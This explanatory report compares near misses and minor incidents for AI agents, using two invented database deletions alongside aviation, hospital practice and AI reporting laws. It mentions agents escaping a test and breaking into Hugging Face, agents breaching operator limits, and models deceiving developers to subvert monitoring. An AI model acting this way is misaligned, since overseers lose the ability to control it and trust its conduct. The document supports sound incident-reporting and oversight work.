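# Near misses, minor incidents and the probability of harm that has not yet occurred

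## What are near misses and minor incidents, and why does the difference matter?

A near miss is an event that did not produce a particular bad outcome but could easily have done so. A minor incident is an event that caused a little harm. Airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals have kept records of both for decades, partly to find faults and partly to judge how likely a serious accident is before one happens. Companies and regulators now face the same task with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue a goal with limited supervision. When an agent does something it should not and causes little or no damage, they have to decide what kind of event it was and what it implies about worse events that have not happened yet.

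Two invented events show the difference between a near miss and a minor incident. In the first, the blocked deletion, a company has an agent clear out unused data. The agent mistakes the live customer database for an abandoned copy and sends a command to delete it. The server rejects the command because the agent's account has no permission to delete live databases, and the customers notice nothing. In the second, the restored table, the same agent deletes a small table of the sales staff's saved searches some weeks later, and no permission setting prevents it. Someone in sales complains, and an engineer has the table restored from a backup ten minutes after the deletion.

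Both stories are plausible. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list the accidental deletion of all of a company's code among the harms that AI systems have already contributed to.

### The basic terms

Harm means damage that has actually happened to people, property, rights, institutions or the environment. The blocked deletion caused no harm, but the restored table caused a little, because it interrupted work for ten minutes and took some of the engineer's time. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), counts financial harm to an organisation as harm to property and sets no minimum amount, so the restored table is an incident under its definition.

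A hazard is a condition or event that could plausibly lead to harm. It can exist for a long time with nothing happening. *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004), a workbook from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, gives the example of untrained nurses handling heavy patients. In the invented company, the standing hazard is an agent that cannot reliably tell live data from dead data and has the tools to delete either. The blocked deletion is also a hazard under the OECD's scheme, because Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards.

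A near miss is always a near miss of a particular outcome, called the reference outcome. For the blocked deletion, the reference outcome is the permanent loss of the customer data. The same event was not a near miss of a data leak, since the command would have destroyed the records without showing them to anyone. Barach and Small, in *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps* (2000), define a near miss as an event that could have had adverse consequences and that matched a real adverse event "in all but outcome". The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004), an American report on hospital data, adds that the harm did not occur because of chance, prevention or mitigation.

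A barrier is anything that can stop an event from causing harm, such as a permission, a filter, a monitor or a person who refuses. The Institute of Medicine describes four steps in a typical near miss: an initial failure, a dangerous situation, inadequate official defences, and recovery by someone who notices the problem and fixes it informally. The blocked deletion ended at the third step because an official defence worked. The case of the restored table went beyond a near miss because the engineer's backup limited the harm but came too late to prevent it.

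Sources define "incident" differently. Perset and Aranda use the word only for events that involve harm. HSE uses it for events and conditions that injure nobody, and calls events that cause injury accidents. Wei and Heim use it for both. Barach and Small reviewed 25 reporting systems outside medicine and found no universally accepted definitions there either. A minor incident, as defined above, always involves harm.

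### Why the harmless event can be the more alarming one

Realised severity is how bad the actual harm was. Potential severity is how bad the harm could credibly have been had the event gone differently. The two are close for the restored table, because at worst the sales staff would have had to rebuild their searches by hand. The blocked deletion has a realised severity of zero, but its potential severity is the loss of every customer record.

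HSE advises employers to set the depth of an investigation by the potential consequences and the likelihood of a repeat, rather than by the injury alone. Its reason is that "pure luck" often decides whether a bad situation ends in a near miss or an accident. According to RoSPA, the British accident-prevention charity, most businesses still base the scale of an investigation on how badly someone was hurt. A company that did this would investigate the restored table and ignore the blocked deletion.

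More than luck may have protected the company in the invented case. A permission setting stopped the command, and perhaps an administrator put it there for exactly this purpose, with a confirmation step and an off-site backup behind it. If so, the blocked deletion is mostly evidence that the defences work, and the restored table is the more useful discovery because it exposes a class of data that nobody had protected. But if the setting was left over from an old configuration, the administrator meant to remove it the following week, and no usable backup existed, then the company was a few days away from losing everything. The two versions look identical from outside, so to rank the events, an investigator has to know which barrier held, why it was there and what stood behind it.

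### How near-miss reporting began

American aviation built its reporting system after a near miss that too few people heard about. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. They descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that was the minimum altitude, and the aircraft hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board.

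Investigators then found that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System in *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), the United pilots reported the ambiguous chart to a new internal programme, their colleagues were warned, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was notified. But there was no accepted way to get the information quickly to other airlines.

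The FAA agreed to pay for a national reporting system but had NASA run it, since NASA did not enforce the rules. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976. Reporting was voluntary and confidential, and pilots who reported promptly could gain limited immunity for non-criminal offences. By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports (NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System, *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies*, 2026), and railways, hospitals and fire services had copied the model.

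### Risk and rates

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines it this way, and the OECD and HSE definitions agree. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. Suppose the company estimates that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its customer database this year, and that the loss would cost €5 million. The expected cost is €5,000. If it also has twenty small outages a year like the restored table, at €50 each, those cost €1,000. Losing the database is then five times as large a risk as the outages, although it has never happened. The weakness of this comparison is that the 1 in 1,000 is somebody's judgement, while the €1,000 comes from records.

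Records yield probabilities by way of rates. A rate is a number of events divided by the exposure, which is the number of tasks, runs, hours or users over which someone counted them. If the agent carried out 20,000 tasks in a year and ten times sent a deletion command that it should not have sent, then:

10 unwanted commands ÷ 20,000 tasks = 0.0005 per task, or 1 in 2,000.

The rate depends as much on the choice of exposure as on the count. If only 500 of those tasks involved deleting anything, the rate per deletion task is 1 in 50. Both figures are correct, but a company that wants to look safe will prefer to report the rate across all tasks.

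A count of reports is hard to interpret without knowing how much activity produced it. NASA's system received 2,568 reports in March 1996 and 8,846 in February 2026. Cabin crew, mechanics, military personnel and others sent only 33 of the 1996 reports, while flight attendants alone sent 1,302 of the 2026 reports. At least a fifth of the increase therefore came from people who had rarely reported before, so the totals don't show that flying became three times as dangerous. Counts can also fall for reasons unrelated to safety. Barach and Small note that reporting dropped when trust between the parties in aviation weakened. Even counts are scarce for AI. According to Computer Weekly, the International AI Safety Report of 2026 found that systematic data on how common and how severe AI harms are remain limited for the vast majority of risks.

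### What depends on the label

After either of the invented events, the company will want to know whether it has to report it. Laws differ on the threshold, but many require a report only when there is harm. If the company calls the restored table a near miss because all the data came back, a real harm may go unreported. Calling the blocked deletion a minor incident is a less obvious error. The company may then file a report, but the label gives nobody a reason to read it closely, even though the whole database could have been lost.

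A regulator cannot avoid the problem by asking for reports of all errors. The World Health Organization's guidelines, as quoted in *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)*, warn that this may bring in an overwhelming number. A regulator also cannot rely on people to report voluntarily. In *Fix and forget or fix and report*, a 2015 study, hospital staff nearly always fixed a near miss or similar problem and moved on without reporting it. Wei and Heim point out that a voluntary channel set up for learning fails if its users expect a fine, which gives a company a motive to choose whichever label carries no penalty.

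The label also changes the statistics. Take the ten unwanted commands again, and say that the permission setting blocked nine of them, including the one aimed at the customer database. The tenth went through and removed the small table. A single wrong label has these effects:

| Labelling of the ten events | Harmful deletions in 20,000 tasks | Share of commands that got past the barrier |
| --- | --- | --- |
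| Correct | 1 | 1 in 10 |
| Restored table entered as a near miss | 0 | 0 in 10 |
| One blocked command entered as a minor incident | 2 | 2 in 10 |

The agent behaved identically in all three rows, but its record is spotless in the second and twice as bad as the truth in the third. Definitions differ in large collections too, though numbers this small exaggerate the effect. Barach and Small put near misses at 3 to 300 times as frequent as adverse events, and the Institute of Medicine puts them at 7 to 100 times. Barach and Small also note that the underlying studies often define and count events differently, so some of that spread probably comes from the labels rather than from real differences between hospitals or factories.

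The right-hand column of the table gives a conditional probability, which here is the probability of harm given that the agent sends an unwanted command. To forecast harm, an analyst would multiply it by the rate of such commands. With correct labels, that gives 1 in 2,000 times 1 in 10, or one harmful deletion in 20,000 tasks. If the restored table is mislabelled, the forecast is zero, and the company may see no point in paying for a better barrier. If a blocked command is mislabelled, the forecast doubles, and the company may spend money on a setting that already worked.

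Even with perfect labels, this calculation assumes that near misses and harmful incidents are the same kind of event. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a 2025 paper on hospital reporting, describes the idea that they share the same causes as one of the founding premises of the practice. Safety experts have held some version of this idea since the 1930s. But in 2004 the Institute of Medicine found it documented only in transport research, where the failures behind railway near misses were largely statistically indistinguishable from those behind accidents that caused damage or injury. The Institute considered it unproven in health care.

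In one hospital study that the Institute cites, orders for modest overdoses were more likely to end in harm than orders for massive ones, because staff were more likely to carry them out. The underlying cause, a lack of knowledge about the drug, was similar in both. Something similar could easily be true of the agent. Administrators might guard a live customer database but forget about a table of saved searches, so they would stop the enormous mistakes and miss the small ones. In that case the figure of 1 in 10, which pools all the commands, would be too high for the database and too low for the small tables, and the company would need to count the two separately before forecasting anything.

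## How do AI laws, agencies and databases draw the line?

No AI law in the European Union, California or New York would require anyone to report either of the two invented deletions, because the blocked one did no harm and the one that was reversed by restoring the table did too little. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, has a definition broad enough to cover both. Guidance that three American agencies published in October 2026 has a separate category for near misses, but the agencies judge them by how close they came to a loss of control rather than to harm. The same event can therefore count as a hazard, a near miss, an incident or none of these, depending on whose definition the company uses.

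### Definitions without a duty to report

Under the OECD's 2024 definition, an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or certain legal protections, or harm to property, communities or the environment. Events that are only potentially harmful, including near misses, are hazards. *Name it to tame it*, an OECD post explaining the terms, also mentions a category of serious AI hazards and leaves each government to choose which incidents and hazards to address.

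The hazard category makes near misses hard to count because it also includes ongoing conditions, such as an agent having more permissions than it needs. A rise in recorded hazards could mean that agents misbehaved more often or that auditors checked more permission settings. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), which compares the main definitions in use, reports that the OECD kept its definition of an incident in the common reporting framework it issued in 2025.

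The AI Incident Database accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. The harm need only be alleged, so a case can enter the database before anyone has established that harm occurred. The number of entries is not a count of harms, because it also includes near harms. One of the classification schemes that the database hosts separates harm that has occurred from harm that may still occur, but Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole collection. The AIAAIC Repository also includes potential harm but limits itself to events that become public, which excludes near misses that companies keep private.

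### Laws that depend on harm

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The restored table doesn't meet this definition because a ten-minute outage is not serious, nor does the blocked deletion, which caused no harm. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those for policing or recruitment, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers have two days to report an infrastructure failure, ten for a death and fifteen for anything else.

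The Act leaves many of the terms in this definition vague or undefined, which DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reports has drawn broad criticism from industry. The European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance intended to clarify them (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins, another law firm, expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one.

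The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. Mondaq's *Commission Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-risk AI Systems* gives new dates of 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. It is unclear whether the postponement also delays the duty to report incidents under Article 73. If it doesn't, companies have to apply that article with only draft guidance.

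Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty in the EU. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). This duty is relevant to AI agents because they can break into a computer system without injuring anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI notified the EU authorities. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required a report of that breach but may not require reports of future ones.

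California's law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers have to report what the law calls critical safety incidents. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
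- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- deception by a model to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Developers have 15 days to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

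Only the deception clause can apply when no harm has happened, and it doesn't cover an agent that breaks through its limits without deceiving its developer. If the blocked deletion had gone through and destroyed €5 million worth of customer data, the agent's developer would still have had nothing to report. California officials decided that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the reporting threshold either, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

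From January 2027, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and their developers. This required review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

Sidhu and colleagues report that the final, amended version of New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of a "critical safety incident", so the deception clause is now law in both states. An earlier version of the Act instead set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

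### Near misses of a loss of control

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published on 16 October by the US national standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test agents. The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI. Their definition of an SI agent describes an ordinary AI agent and does not imply superhuman ability.

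An SI control incident happens when agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits an operator has set on their task, or the measures that keep humans in charge. It need not do any damage or affect anyone outside the company. An SI control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". The reference outcome is therefore a breach of the agent's limits. If an agent escapes its test environment, looks around and does nothing else, the escape is a control incident under this guidance but only a hazard under the OECD's scheme.

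The blocked deletion looks like a control near miss, since the agent went beyond its task and the permission setting stopped it. The restored table is harder to classify. The agent deleted something it should have left alone, but an operator might not consider the deletion of a few saved searches "significant". The classification also depends on the cause. If an outsider had planted a hidden instruction to delete the database, the agencies would regard the deletion as instructed, and it would not count as the primary cause of a control incident, however much data it destroyed.

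The new terms also don't match older American ones. The federal definition of a cybersecurity incident includes an event that "imminently jeopardizes" information or systems. A security team could correctly log the blocked deletion as a cybersecurity incident while the team running the agent logs it as a control near miss.

The choice of reference outcome greatly affects the statistics. Suppose an agent tries to exceed its limits 100 times, succeeds 10 times and does damage once, and that every attempt could easily have done damage. If the reference outcome is a loss of control, there are 10 incidents and 90 near misses, or 9 near misses per incident. If the reference outcome is harm, there are 99 near misses and 1 incident. An analyst who applied one company's ratio to another company's records would be wrong by a factor of 11 if the two used different definitions.

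| Text | Must there be harm? | Does it cover near misses? | What triggers a report? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD definitions (2024 and 2025) | For an incident, yes; for a hazard, no | Yes, as hazards | Nothing, because the definitions create no duty |
| AI Incident Database | No | Yes, as "near harm" | Anyone may submit a case |
| EU AI Act, Articles 3(49) and 73 | Yes, though a breach of fundamental-rights obligations may be enough | No | A serious incident with a high-risk system |
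| California's SB 53 | Yes, except under the deception clause | Only under that clause | A critical safety incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | As in California | A critical safety incident |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | No | Yes, measured against a loss of control | Nothing is mandatory, but one practice is to notify the government |

### A test on ten real cases

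Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried out a set of reporting criteria on actual events. They began with 27 candidate criteria from AI regulation, AI incident databases and fields such as health and finance, and reduced them to eight. An assessor applies the eight in order, as a flowchart:

1. Did AI help cause the event?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, as they often do for military uses?
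3. Is it serious enough to escalate at once, whether or not harm has followed? Help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would qualify, as would stolen model weights or a developer's loss of control.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier events, so that they should be assessed together?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
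6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has it caused permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The criteria are used to decide whether to escalate an event for international coordination, send an alert so that others can share information or offer support, or discard it. Gomez and colleagues applied them to ten documented incidents, as in a tabletop exercise. For each incident, they asked whether the criteria would have led to escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then varied the facts, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the decision changed.

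| Incident | Result | What mattered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State-sponsored cyber-espionage using Claude Code | Escalate | Met a condition for immediate escalation |
| Sexualised deepfakes made with Grok | Escalate | Severe once grouped together |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Severe once grouped together |
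| Coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer | Alert | Operator and model unknown |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | AI involvement unconfirmed |
| Military targeting systems | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to alert authorities about a violent user | Discard | AI not a cause of the violence |
| Russian influence campaigns | Escalate | Repeated, cross-border and irreversible |
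| Propaganda planted in AI training data | Escalate | Repeated, cross-border and irreversible |

The Moltbook case shows how much realised and potential severity can differ. Security researchers got into the exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which programs use in place of passwords. Gomez and colleagues rated the realised harm at level 2–3 and the potential harm, had someone exploited the access, at level 4–5. A test based only on realised harm would not have captured this more serious possibility. The near-miss question covered it, but that question alone can lead to at most an alert.

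The ricin case was classed as "discard" for a different reason: nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology. It was a near miss of a terrorist attack, since Indian authorities broke up the alleged plot before anyone died. If investigators later proved that a chatbot had helped with the poison, the case would presumably meet the condition for immediate escalation. A regulator that follows these criteria would therefore have to keep discarded cases and review them when new evidence arrives.

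Gomez and colleagues also identify four ways in which current rules lead to under-detection.

**Rules often require confirmed harm before a report is due, even for dangers that call for earlier action.** A developer may discover that someone stole a model's weights but never learn what the thief did with them. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. Gomez and colleagues quote this clause as covering property damage too, but the clause that governs developers' reports does not mention it. They contrast this with the World Health Organization's rules, under which a single case of smallpox must be reported. They want equally early reports where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can observe both the danger and its result.

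**Rules treat each event separately.** At the peak, users of Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. One image might rate level 2–3, but Gomez and colleagues rate millions of such images at level 4–5. The EU already requires banks and other financial firms to combine technology incidents that share a root cause. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) similarly object that the Commission's draft guidance assumes that one system fails on one occasion. They point to fuel prices in Germany, which rose when pricing algorithms reacted to each other without explicit coordination.

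**Some thresholds are hard to apply.** A developer cannot easily tell from its own data whether it has infringed a law on fundamental rights. California's figures are clear but so high that a breach causing documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below them. The EU's rules for financial firms set lower thresholds that a company can measure, such as 100,000 affected clients, a disruption of more than 24 hours or a loss of more than €100,000.

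**Some harms have no clear beginning or end**, so there is no single event to report. For example, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a normal level for such harms and requiring a report when the rate rises above it, as banks do with fraud losses.

The test supports these conclusions only in part. Gomez and colleagues applied their own criteria to the ten cases, not the EU Act or SB 53, and also judged which results were correct. Their criticisms of the laws come mainly from reading the texts. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide the cases differently, and at least two cases look open to dispute. They report that the deepfakes and the psychological harm both escalated on severity once grouped, although neither reached level 4 in any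 single category of harm on a quantified scale. The narrower finding about confirmed harm is more reliable, because anyone can check it against the wording of the laws.

How incidents are grouped also affects the calculated rate. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it is still unsettled when an incident begins and ends, what separates a near miss from a realised incident, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If the invented agent's ten unwanted commands all came from the same fault, a company could report either ten events in 20,000 tasks (1 in 2,000) or one event (1 in 20,000). A regulator looking for the cause may prefer the single event, but an analyst estimating how often the barrier will face a bad command needs all ten.

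### Should the law require reports of near misses?

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published by the research institute GovAI on 18 September 2026, points out that the public heard about the recent agent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, but these did not reliably reveal the incidents or lead to independent investigations.

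GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of serious cases, better ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it, rules on what data developers must keep, and a requirement to fix failures and share the lessons. Companies that report early and candidly would get some legal protection, initially as a pilot.

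Gomez and colleagues also argue that developers are usually the only people who can observe a hazard before it causes harm, and that they have the least reason to report it. Other people may be able to assess the harm but never learn about the event that led to it. Voluntary reporting depends on the developer choosing to tell them.

OpenAI supports part of the change. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" would extend the law to some events that cause no harm. But the proposal requires only monitoring, and only for intrusions into other organisations, so it would not cover the blocked deletion.

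The main practical objection is volume. If AI had the 3 to 300 near misses per adverse event that Barach and Small give for other industries, a regulator that receives 10 reports of harm a year would receive between 30 and 3,000 reports of near misses. Many would be trivial, and someone would have to read them all to find the few that matter. Sidhu and colleagues describe the same difficulty inside companies, where automated monitors produce so many alerts that checking them takes considerable staff time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls for "timely notification of actionable information to the right sets of actors" in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). That is compatible with mandatory reporting but hard to reconcile with sending every near miss to a regulator.

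Companies also worry about cost and legal exposure. The complaints about vague terms in the EU Act would apply even more to near misses, since a company would have to judge what could have happened as well as what did. A report might also give a regulator or an opponent in court evidence that the company knew about a weakness. The fear of fines that Wei and Heim describe for voluntary channels would remain under a legal duty. Companies would have to report, but they could still describe a near miss as routine behaviour. GovAI's proposal for legal protection is meant to address this problem.

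None of these sources opposes mandatory near-miss reporting outright. Their objections apply most strongly to a duty to report every near miss, and much less to a duty limited to a short list of dangerous events, such as stolen weights or an agent's escape from a test. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, favour a mix of reporting systems, based on experience in other sectors. One workable division would make reporting mandatory for the short list and leave the rest to a confidential voluntary channel. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, California still has to decide how to sort incident information.

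The right division also depends on what the reports are for. Wei and Heim, who looked at nine reporting systems in other industries, list several uses, including discovering new risks, evaluating safety measures and estimating risks for insurance. One detailed report may be enough to reveal a new risk, but an insurer needs consistent counts, which a voluntary channel is unlikely to supply. A mandatory list would give better counts of the events on it, if developers notice them.

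Developers may fail to notice many near misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A near miss often gives nobody a reason to complain, so companies would probably rely more on monitors to detect near misses than to detect incidents that cause harm. That is a reason to combine a duty to report with a duty to monitor, as OpenAI's proposal partly does.

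On 28 October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small international pilot for sharing reports of AI incidents. He cited aviation as a model and noted that near misses may not trigger existing reporting requirements, according to *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* in The Straits Times. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written after the American elections in November, Wiblin saw tentative signs that large majorities in Congress might support mandatory incident reporting.

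Reports would still not be enough to calculate an incident rate. California's reporting form must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The law does not require the developer to state how many tasks or test runs the model had carried out. A regulator could receive a report of every escape from a test environment without knowing whether agents escape once in a hundred runs or once in a million. If legislators take up GovAI's recommendation on data that developers must keep, they could easily add the number of runs to the list.

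## What tests separate a near miss from a minor incident?

Safety specialists use at least four tests to tell a near miss from a minor incident. Workplace regulators check whether anyone was hurt or anything was damaged, hospitals check whether the error reached the patient, and air safety boards and chemical companies check how much margin remained. Researchers who study medication errors also estimate how bad the result could have been. The four tests sometimes classify the two invented deletions differently.

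### The four tests

Under the outcome test, an event is a near miss if it could have caused harm but didn't. OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, uses this test in its own safety manual, which defines a near miss as an unintentional incident that could have resulted in injury, illness, or damage to equipment or the environment. By this test, the blocked deletion is still a near miss and the restored table is still a minor incident.

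The reach test, which comes from health care, is whether the error reached the patient. *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety* (Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues, 2009) defines terms for the World Health Organization (WHO) and illustrates them with a blood transfusion. If someone connects a unit of blood to the wrong patient's line but notices before the infusion starts, the event is a near miss. If the blood goes in and happens to be compatible, the event is a no-harm incident. If the blood is incompatible and the patient dies, the event is a harmful incident. AHRQ, the American agency for research on health-care quality, also reserves "near miss" for events that did not reach the patient.

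To apply the reach test to an agent, we have to decide what takes the place of the patient. If it is the data, the blocked deletion is a near miss and the restored table is a harmful incident. If the agent had deleted the table at 3 a.m. and an automatic job had restored it before anyone came to work, the event would be a no-harm incident under the reach test and a near miss under the outcome test.

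Health-care sources mix the two tests. *Decision algorithm for when to use the ICD-11 3-part model*, a guide to coding harm in the international classification of diseases, includes a patient who falls after leaving the bathroom and is unhurt. The guide calls this a near miss, but under the WHO terms it is a no-harm incident because the fall happened to the patient. *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care* raises a more serious objection, that the WHO scheme cannot separate incidents that carried no risk from those in which someone stepped in just in time. For example, if the server had blocked the agent from deleting an empty test table, the reach test would put that event in the same class as the attempt on the customer database.

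The lost-margin test measures how close an event came to the bad outcome. The UK Airprox Board, which assesses reports of aircraft flying too close together, uses five categories. The UK Airprox Board's *UKAB Findings on Contributory Factors and Risk* (2019) describes them for its members:

- A: a serious risk of collision, where "providence played a major part" in preventing one
- B: safety margins much below normal, or emergency action at the last minute
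- C: degraded safety but no risk of collision, for instance because a pilot saw the other aircraft early enough to avoid it
- D: too little information to judge, or conflicting evidence
- E: normal safety standards, despite the report

Members have to rate the risk of a collision and ignore how much harm it would have caused. A near miss between two gliders would therefore get the same category as an equally close one between two airliners. The category of the blocked deletion depends on the defences. A deliberate permission setting with a working backup points to category C, and a leftover setting with no backup points to category A.

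Oil and chemical companies use a related scheme, the American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 754. Tier 1 covers the more serious releases of material and Tier 2 the less serious ones. Tier 3 covers challenges to safety systems, such as an automatic shutdown that stops a tank from overflowing, and can include releases too small for Tier 2. Tier 4 covers weaknesses in routine safety work, such as overdue inspections. By analogy, the blocked deletion belongs in Tier 3, and the restored table might too, because the loss was so small.

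The potential-severity test rates an event by the harm it could have caused, regardless of what happened. *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, a study of intravenous feeding in a children's intensive care unit, describes an example. Three senior specialists in newborn care from other hospitals rated each prescribing error as if it had reached the child, without knowing the actual outcome.

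| Test | Blocked deletion | Restored table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | Near miss | Minor incident |
| Reach | Near miss | Harmful incident, or a no-harm incident if nobody needed the searches |
| Lost margin | Anything from "no risk" to "serious risk", depending on the defences | No margin left before the deletion, and one backup after it |
| Potential severity | Very high: every customer record | Low: staff rebuild their searches by hand |

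The outcome and reach tests rank the blocked deletion as the milder event, no matter how weak the company's defences were. The lost-margin test can distinguish a company with good defences from one that was lucky. Only the potential-severity test depends on what the agent was trying to delete.

### A near miss of what?

The tests also conflict because their users have different outcomes in mind, and "near miss" is an incomplete description until someone names the outcome that was missed. An OSHA training course defines a near miss as an incident that "could have caused serious injury or illness but did not". A worker who scrapes a hand on a machine that could have cut it off has had a near miss under that definition, but an injury under the wording in OSHA's manual.

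*Near Misses*, a safety leaflet from Mississippi State University Extension, attributes a third definition to OSHA, in which nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. Yet its examples include a scrape that could have been an amputation. The scrape is both a minor incident, if the reference outcome is any injury, and a near miss, if the reference outcome is an amputation.

Even a fatal accident can be a near miss of something worse. In 1961 an American bomber carrying two nuclear bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of the crew. The crash was also a near miss of a nuclear explosion, since by some accounts a single switch prevented one of the bombs from detonating.

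The temporary loss of the table was therefore a minor incident because it interrupted work, and a near miss for permanent data loss because only the backup saved the searches. It may be a full incident if the reference outcome is a breach of the agent's limits, as in the American agencies' guidance. It is harder to decide whether it was also a near miss for losing the customer database. It was if the agent could easily have picked that database instead, which the blocked deletion a few weeks earlier suggests.

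Engineers who use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for working out how complex systems become unsafe, start by naming the losses they want to avoid. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applies the method to an AI company whose agent runs experiments with confidential code. He lists six losses to the company: intellectual property, research productivity, reputation, money, legal compliance and the capacity to operate. He links four of them to one hazard, the agent sending sensitive data to outsiders.

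Suppose such an agent posted code on a public website and the company took it down before anyone copied it. This would be a near miss for loss of intellectual property. If a journalist had noticed the post, it could also be an actual loss of reputation. Mylius adds that a full analysis might cover losses to other people, such as harm to national security, so the company has to decide which kinds of loss to count and whose losses to include.

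Almost any event can be called a near miss if the assessor can choose the outcome afterwards. The word "easily" in the definition excludes the most far-fetched outcomes, but assessors can still disagree about many others. It is safer to fix a short list of outcomes in advance. The invented company could pick permanent data loss, disclosure of data, interrupted work and a breach of the agent's limits, and classify every event against all four. An analyst who wants the rate of data loss would then use only the labels for data loss.

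### Hard cases

Even after the outcome is named, people can disagree about whether harm occurred, and some harm is found late. If the backup of the saved searches was a day old, a salesperson might discover three weeks later that a search from the morning of the deletion is missing. The near miss of permanent data loss would then become a minor incident, although nothing new had happened to the data.

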